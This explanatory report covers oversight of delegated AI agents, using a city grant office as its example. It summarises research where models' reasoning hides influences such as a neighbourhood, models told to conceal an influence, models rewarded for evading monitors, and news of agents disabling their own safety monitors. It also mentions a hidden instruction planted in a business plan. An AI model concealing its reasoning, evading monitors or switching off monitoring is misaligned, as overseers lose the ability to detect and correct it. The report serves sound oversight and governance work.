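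*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that models could rarely answer without reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each. The researchers removed one fact at a time and compared about 1,000 answers with the fact to about 1,000 without it. The main result includes only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought.

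If a fact raises the rate of correct answers from p0 to p1, then at least this share of the correct answers given with the fact must owe something to it:

(p1 − p0) / p1

A second model then judged how often the reasoning used the fact. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never used either.

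The same measure applies to the grant office example, where the outside model refuses 60% of applicants overall. Without the address, it would refuse 40%, assuming it has no other clue to the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood therefore contributes to at least a third of its refusals, since (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. If its reasoning mentioned the neighbourhood as a factor in only 5% of refusals, it would disclose at most about 15% of the influence (0.05 / 0.33).

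Bürger and colleagues also checked whether the model had only adjusted its answer at the end. They took reasoning the model had written without the fact and added the fact at the point where it had settled on an answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the written reasoning without appearing in it. In the grant case, a street name might similarly make each step of a sales forecast a little more pessimistic.

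The study used only harmless tasks, and the largest of its four models had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to succeed when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the property in question. A complicated plan to deceive the officer might require that, but a prejudice about a street probably doesn't.

#### Influence without an instruction

Duzan and Stickland tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks closer to the grant office's. In one task, models rated job candidates, essays and medical cases on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers added an irrelevant detail to the prompt, such as that an essay's author was the grader's boss. In one version the detail was a passing remark, and in another the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5, which was told which detail to look for, then checked the reasoning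 for signs of its influence.

When the user told the models to conceal the influence, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behaviour, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. When the detail was only a passing remark or an unmentioned pattern, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third. It stayed about the same in the fourth, programming.

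Duzan and Stickland also added instructions of the kind a developer might use to keep a model on topic. In everyday choices such as booking a flight, these cut detection from 16% to 5%, but the irrelevant details still influenced the choice. An instruction to "focus on the finances" could likewise lead the solvency specialist to stop writing about the neighbourhood while still being influenced by it. The city still has to include its rule in the briefing, but it can't treat a trace that never mentions the neighbourhood as proof that the specialist followed the rule.

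The monitor did better when the models had to work harder to use the detail. When the models had to connect several scattered facts to discover, for instance, that an airline's contractor had withheld wages, the monitor's detection rate on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%.

#### When the monitor has the text but misjudges it

Li and colleagues argue that evidence about a model's reasoning has to be separate from evidence about a monitor. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline can. Reasoning can be faithful without the behaviour being monitorable, and vice versa.

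In Li and colleagues' first case study, models looked for security flaws in code. Changing a pattern in one model's internal activity that was associated with a reasoning step changed some of its verdicts, which is some evidence that the written step mattered. The researchers then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked it to label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury labelled 42% of the main model's analyses correctly, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, it recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. Two people who labelled the analyses agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

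In the second case study, models received hints that appeared to come from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule based only on the final answers did just as well, so the result didn't show that reading the reasoning had helped. The grant office should therefore compare a monitor that reads W with one that reads only verdicts. If both find the same problems, the traces may not be worth using.

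More text can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by UK AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the traces that contained a violation when it saw only a record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of traces or explain why the monitor did worse, so the result is weak evidence about monitors in general. The monitor may have missed more violations because it accepted the agent's justifications. In other experiments, reading the reasoning has helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

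### Making the reasoning readable again

The first remedy is to collect all the traces for a decision under one identifier. When the bakery applies, software assigns its file a case number and attaches that number to every later request, including requests from one delegate to another. Each record contains the briefing, the documents, the delegate's reasoning and answer, the model's version, and the number of the request that led to the record. The monitor can then trace the sales forecast back to the remark about the street.

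This takes storage and creates a privacy problem, since the traces may contain employees' pay and the terms of the brother's loan. The city has to decide who may read them and when to delete them. Reading more traces also produces more false alarms, so the monitor should read the traces of one decision together and raise at most one alert. Reading them together also lets it detect influences that are visible only across several traces.

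A monitor that uses the same model as the delegate has no information gap, according to Anwar and colleagues, because it can predict exactly how the delegate would act on its reasoning. But it may share the delegate's blind spots, a risk that UK AISI raised about its own simulation. Providers may also restrict which monitors can be used. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective. The city should settle in its contract whether it will receive raw reasoning or a summary, and which monitors may read it.

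The city's own agents should exchange text. This gives up any accuracy gained by transferring caches directly, and the text may still leave out something important. But an officer can read a message, compare it with the city's rules and show it to an applicant. For an outside provider's internal systems, the city can only require text in the contract and ask for evidence that the provider complies.

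Monitoring should also cover everything an agent starts. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Agents therefore shouldn't control this setting. Ordinary software can attach the monitor whenever a subagent starts, and refuse to start one if the monitor doesn't respond. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its additional monitoring would add around 20% to the computing power its models require. The increase might be larger or smaller for a grant office with shorter tasks.

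The city should also be careful how it uses the monitor's alerts. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for getting past a monitor, the models' reasoning became less informative on all three tasks. A city that rewrites its briefings until the alerts stop, or chooses the provider with the fewest alerts, applies a milder version of the same pressure. It may end up with a specialist that still uses the neighbourhood but never mentions it.

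If the provider won't disclose W, or the city doubts that W is honest, the city can test for the influence directly. It can run 200 old applications twice, once as they are and once with details from a different neighbourhood. The second version has to change street names and typical rents as well as the address, because the model could infer the location from any of them. If the model rejects 60% of applicants in one version and 40% in the other, the 20-point difference is about twice the margin of error, which is roughly ten points. The test can't identify which applicants were treated unfairly, but this result is enough reason to stop using the model until the provider can explain the difference.

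## Who supervises and who answers for the decision

Even if software collects all the traces behind the bakery's refusal, the officer who signs it needs time to read them. Suppose the grant agent starts five subagents and each of those starts five more. That makes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 contexts. If each takes four minutes to read, a full review takes 124 minutes, and an officer who did nothing else could finish three in a working day. Reviewing 1,000 applications would take about 2,070 hours, which is longer than one person works in a year.

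The officer could read a sample instead. If three of the 31 contexts contain a fault and the officer reads three at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (28/31 × 27/30 × 26/29) ≈ 0.27

To raise that chance above 90%, the officer would have to read 17 contexts, which takes 68 minutes.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Management researchers call the number of workers that one manager can supervise effectively the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI and ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, because the answer depends on the task and on how much the organisation will pay for reliability. A city can work out its own number from the time it allows for each file. In half an hour, the officer can read seven contexts, so a design that produces 31 produces far too many.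 A single agent that consults one solvency specialist leaves only two contexts, or eight minutes of reading, which is a good reason to delegate sparingly.

Four minutes per context may also be an underestimate. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a team of five agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read it.

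Checking only the result is quicker but can miss a bad method. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the test, and the team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps. A subagent could similarly treat one month of the bakery's bank statements as typical, get the right answer by luck, and then misjudge the next seasonal business.

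Passi and Singh want developers to show supervisors a few informative cues instead of everything. A researcher in the same laboratory checks a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should move in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The grants officer could have one screen showing the bakery's cash, the debts due within twelve months and the assumption that matters most. Such cues save time but miss some errors. The researcher described one that shifts every label by one video frame and leaves the plot looking plausible, so the office still needs to review some files in full.

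### What a delegate's signature proves

While the city runs every agent itself, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, the officer can at least open any context. Once another organisation runs some of the agents, the city can no longer inspect or change those agents on its own authority.

Suppose the city's agent, A, asks a vendor's solvency model, B, for a finding, and B gets a sales forecast from a third company's model, C. The city has a contract with B's vendor but none with the company behind C, and the vendor may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that A supervise C indirectly, through an attestation, which is a signed statement about C's work:

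1. C returns the forecast to B, with evidence that it did the work properly.
2. B checks the forecast and writes a short report, for example that C completed the task with a quality score of 0.87.
3. B signs the report with a cryptographic key that only B holds.
4. A checks B's own work, then checks the signed report to confirm that B has verified C's.

If a bad forecast leads to a wrong refusal, the city's contract makes B's vendor liable for the whole finding, even if the vendor's supplier was at fault. The vendor can then try to recover its loss from C's company under their own contract.

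The signature proves that someone with B's key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, that B read C's reasoning or that C ignored the bakery's neighbourhood. Suppose ten of every 100 forecasts from C are wrong. If B checks them and catches six of the ten, it signs 94 reports, four with wrong forecasts. If B reads none of them, it signs all 100, including the ten with wrong forecasts. The signatures are valid in both cases, so A can't tell from them whether B checked the forecasts.

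Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. A certificate shows that B's checks worked during the audit, but B may not have applied them to the bakery's file. The city could therefore require in its contract that an auditor regularly slip 20 flawed forecasts into the material B receives. At the rate in the example, B would catch about twelve if it checks the forecasts and none if it signs everything.

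Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. Such a proof settles whether a calculator's sum is right, but a language model's finding could still be unsound, even though the proof would establish which model produced it and from which accounts. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs add delay and computing costs.

For long chains, they propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. In practice, a company has to accept the liability, because a model has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that a human operator knows a bad decision may damage their career, whereas the consequences of an AI system's decision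 fall on the people and organisations around it. Liability can make the vendor more careful, but it affects the model only through how the vendor sets the model up. So if the contract requires the vendor to get the officer's consent before B consults another model, software should block the call until the officer agrees.

### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

An attestation arrives after the work is done. Permissions limit the damage beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent that delegates a task to pass on only the access that the task requires, so that permissions shrink along the chain. For the bakery, they might look like this:

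| System | What it may read | What it may do | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant agent | The bakery's whole file | Write a draft and consult the specialist | When the officer signs |
| Solvency specialist | The accounts and loan details | Search the insolvency register and request a forecast | When it returns its finding |
| Forecasting model | Monthly sales totals | Return a forecast | After ten minutes |

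None of the three can open another applicant's file, send an email or make a payment. If the business plan contains a hidden instruction to send the accounts elsewhere, the agent may be fooled, but it can't send them. Security researchers call a program tricked into misusing its valid access a "confused deputy". The forecasting model can't reveal what the employees earn because it never receives that information.

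Permission to use data should also be separate from permission to share it. The specialist needs to read the accounts, but that doesn't qualify it to judge which other models can be trusted with them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want rules about which permissions each agent may grant, and they want permissions to be revoked automatically along the whole chain if an agent behaves suspiciously.

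Common access systems handle this poorly. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token that lists what it may do. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains that a token's content is fixed once issued, that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens, and that agents may attempt actions nobody thought to list. The paper proposes software that checks each request when the agent makes it. The agent must have its own identity, hold authority delegated by a user, and stay within the limits of that authority, such as an expiry time. The software also records who authorised what. Formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial data sets support the design, but it still needs a trial in a working organisation.

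### The record behind one refusal

Suppose the city refuses the grant and the bakery's owner appeals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes the oversight that can stop an action from the governance that makes an organisation answer for it. Governance covers who authorised the action, what record makes it reviewable, who may question it and what repair is still possible. For the bakery, the city would need the following record:

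| What the record contains | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The criteria in force and the name of the officer who authorised the agent to apply them | Whether the agent had the authority to assess the file and used the right rules |
| Every handoff, with the model's version, the company that runs it, its permissions and its briefing | Who worked on the file, and on what terms |
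| The documents each delegate received, its answer and reasons, and any attestation | What evidence each finding rests on, and where the city has only someone's word |
| The checks that people and programs made, including those that failed | Whether anyone noticed the problem before the refusal |
| The agent's provisional view, its recommendation and the reason for any change | How much the specialist's answer mattered |
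| The officer's own view, decision and reasons | Whether the officer judged the case or only signed it |
| The refusal letter, the fact that would reverse the decision, and the deadline and contact for an appeal | Whether the owner had a fair chance to object |

Suppose the owner sends a letter in which her brother agrees not to ask for his 15,000 euros before 2029. The reviewer looks up the solvency finding and sees that it includes the loan in this year's debts. Without the loan, the bakery owes 14,000 euros this year and has 19,000 available, so the reason for refusal no longer holds. The reviewer doesn't have to run any model again, which matters because the vendor may have replaced the model since the decision.

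Most accounts of accountable delegation concentrate on the person who uses the agent. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) sets five conditions for legitimate delegation. Users must authorise it, its scope must have limits, and users must be able to understand what the agent did, contest it, and keep the skills to judge it. The bakery's owner isn't a user and never delegated anything, so she also needs reasons in plain language and access to a person who can reverse the refusal.

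That person shouldn't be the officer who signed it. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action shouldn't also be its only approver and auditor, and the same reasoning applies to people. The city must also be able to correct mistakes, so it should hold back part of its grant budget to pay applicants who win appeals. If it expects three successful appeals a year for grants of 20,000 euros each, it needs a reserve of 60,000 euros.

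### The dispute over human oversight

The record has a place for the officer's own view, but the officer may not have one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current practice makes people less able to provide the supervision it requires. People who receive many approval requests stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who see the agent's recommendation before forming a view tend to agree with it. Supervisors who rarely have to step in lose track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, in which developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train systems to produce plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and haven't shown that it occurs.

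Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, reach a similar conclusion. They say a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, observe what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. They found that developers concentrate on intervention, for example by adding a pause button, but this is of little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. They think a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. If something then goes wrong, the supervisor becomes a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others caused. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

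Others expect better tools to solve the problem, including AI systems that review the work of other AI systems. This is attractive because it could help an officer catch more faulty files with about the same amount of reading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files each contain three faulty contexts among their 31. An AI reviewer reads everything, flags 80% of the faulty contexts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The officer then has about 3,200 flagged contexts to read, or roughly three per file. If the reviewer's misses are independent, it flags at least one fault in 99% of the faulty files (1 − 0.2³), whereas reading three contexts per file at random would find one in only 27%.

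Critics can also point to these numbers. Only 120 of the 3,200 flags are correct, so the officer finds a real fault in about one of every 27 flagged contexts. If a tired officer recognises only half of the flagged faults, they find at least one fault in 78% of faulty files, down from 99%. If the three faults in a file have a common cause, the reviewer may catch all of them or none, and even an alert officer would then find only 80% of the faulty files.

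The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and consider "guardian agents" that would warn a supervisor whose attention is slipping. They object to relying on tools alone, because an explanation can be wrong or bias its reader, and because no interface can remove the fatigue of a long shift. They also discuss the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine only have to judge its results, whereas supervisors of agents have to authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. This distinction is fair, but people may still improve with practice.

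Existing research doesn't yet show who is right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on the subject is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI systems in real workplaces.

A city can collect some evidence of its own. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether the supervisor notices them. If the office plants 20 and requires 15 catches to pass, an officer who normally catches 90% will almost always pass, and one who catches half will almost always fail. The office could also have officers record their own view of some files before they see the recommendation. It could check, too, whether officers are spending less time on each review while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements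 are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well. The city should use the results to arrange breaks, rotate staff or reduce the workload, and keep them out of performance reviews.

### What supervisors forget

Even a well-rested officer can supervise an agent only if they still know how to assess a business. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to take over in the hardest cases. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have the same effect. If agents handle all the routine files, officers will see only the unusual ones and won't have the experience to judge them.

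Mitchell and colleagues summarise studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and too much reliance on the system's answers. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. New staff may be at greater risk because they may never learn the skills that supervision requires. Experienced people also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field.

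This evidence makes it plausible that grants officers would lose skill, but doesn't show how much or how quickly. Brain connectivity during essay writing is a poor measure of whether someone would notice a missing repayment date. The city could measure that skill directly by giving officers old applications like those it uses to test the agent and comparing the officers' error rates from year to year.

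Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegation system occasionally give people tasks an agent could have done, to maintain their skills. If officers decided 50 of 1,000 files a year without help, at 90 minutes each, they would spend 75 hours on them. The office would also still have someone who could do the work if the vendor withdrew its model.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is broadly the organisation that develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, supervisors must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the system, interpret its output, override or disregard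 it, and intervene.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An officer with four minutes for 31 contexts arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act doesn't specify how many files one person may supervise or how long a review should take.

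These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards meant to detail the requirements arrive late. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the core requirements haven't changed. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. For public authorities the exemption is temporary, and the original Act gave their older systems until 2 August 2030 to comply.

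The grant agent may not count as high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services, but its entries on public benefits and creditworthiness concern natural persons. A grant to a company probably falls outside them, but a grant to a bakery owned by a sole trader is a harder case. The city needs legal advice on this, though it could adopt the two articles as its own standard either way.

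### When another company's model decides

Suppose the agent is high-risk and only passes on the decision of a vendor's model. Legal 500's *A Human In The Loop, Data Under Control* (2026) emphasises that the parties' duties depend on their roles. One organisation can have several roles. If the city connected the models itself and runs the resulting system under its own name, it may be the provider as well as the deployer, and would then also have to meet the design duties in Article 14.

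Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the European Commission's November 2026 guidelines on Article 50, which covers transparency, define the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. The deployer doesn't need technical control of the system. A company that hires an advertising agency isn't a deployer if it doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI, but it probably is one if it selects the tools. By that reasoning, a city that chooses a solvency model and decides when its agent consults it is a deployer, even though the model runs on the vendor's computers. The city might not be a deployer if it bought a report from an accountant who used AI without being asked to. The guidelines interpret Article 50, so applying them to Article 26 is an inference.

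Article 14 doesn't say whether effective oversight includes access to the reasoning of a model that the main system consults. Deployers must keep logs only if they control them, which may exclude everything the vendor stores. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but such an agreement is hard to arrange if an agent picks a delegate while it is working.

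Other recent publications don't settle these questions. In October, DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the code for developers of general-purpose models. The code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks. These roles are inside the developer's own organisation and don't determine who answers to the bakery's owner. Technical standards may eventually clarify what Article 14 demands in practice, but their development has drawn criticism. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

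Until there are clearer rules, the city has to settle these points in its contract. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure audit rights, including access to incident records and an independent review. The contract should also guarantee access to the solvency model's reasoning, name every other model the vendor may consult, and require the vendor to keep its records until the time for an appeal has passed. If the vendor won't agree, the city can still use the model for a second opinion, but the officer shouldn't sign a refusal based on the model's conclusion alone.
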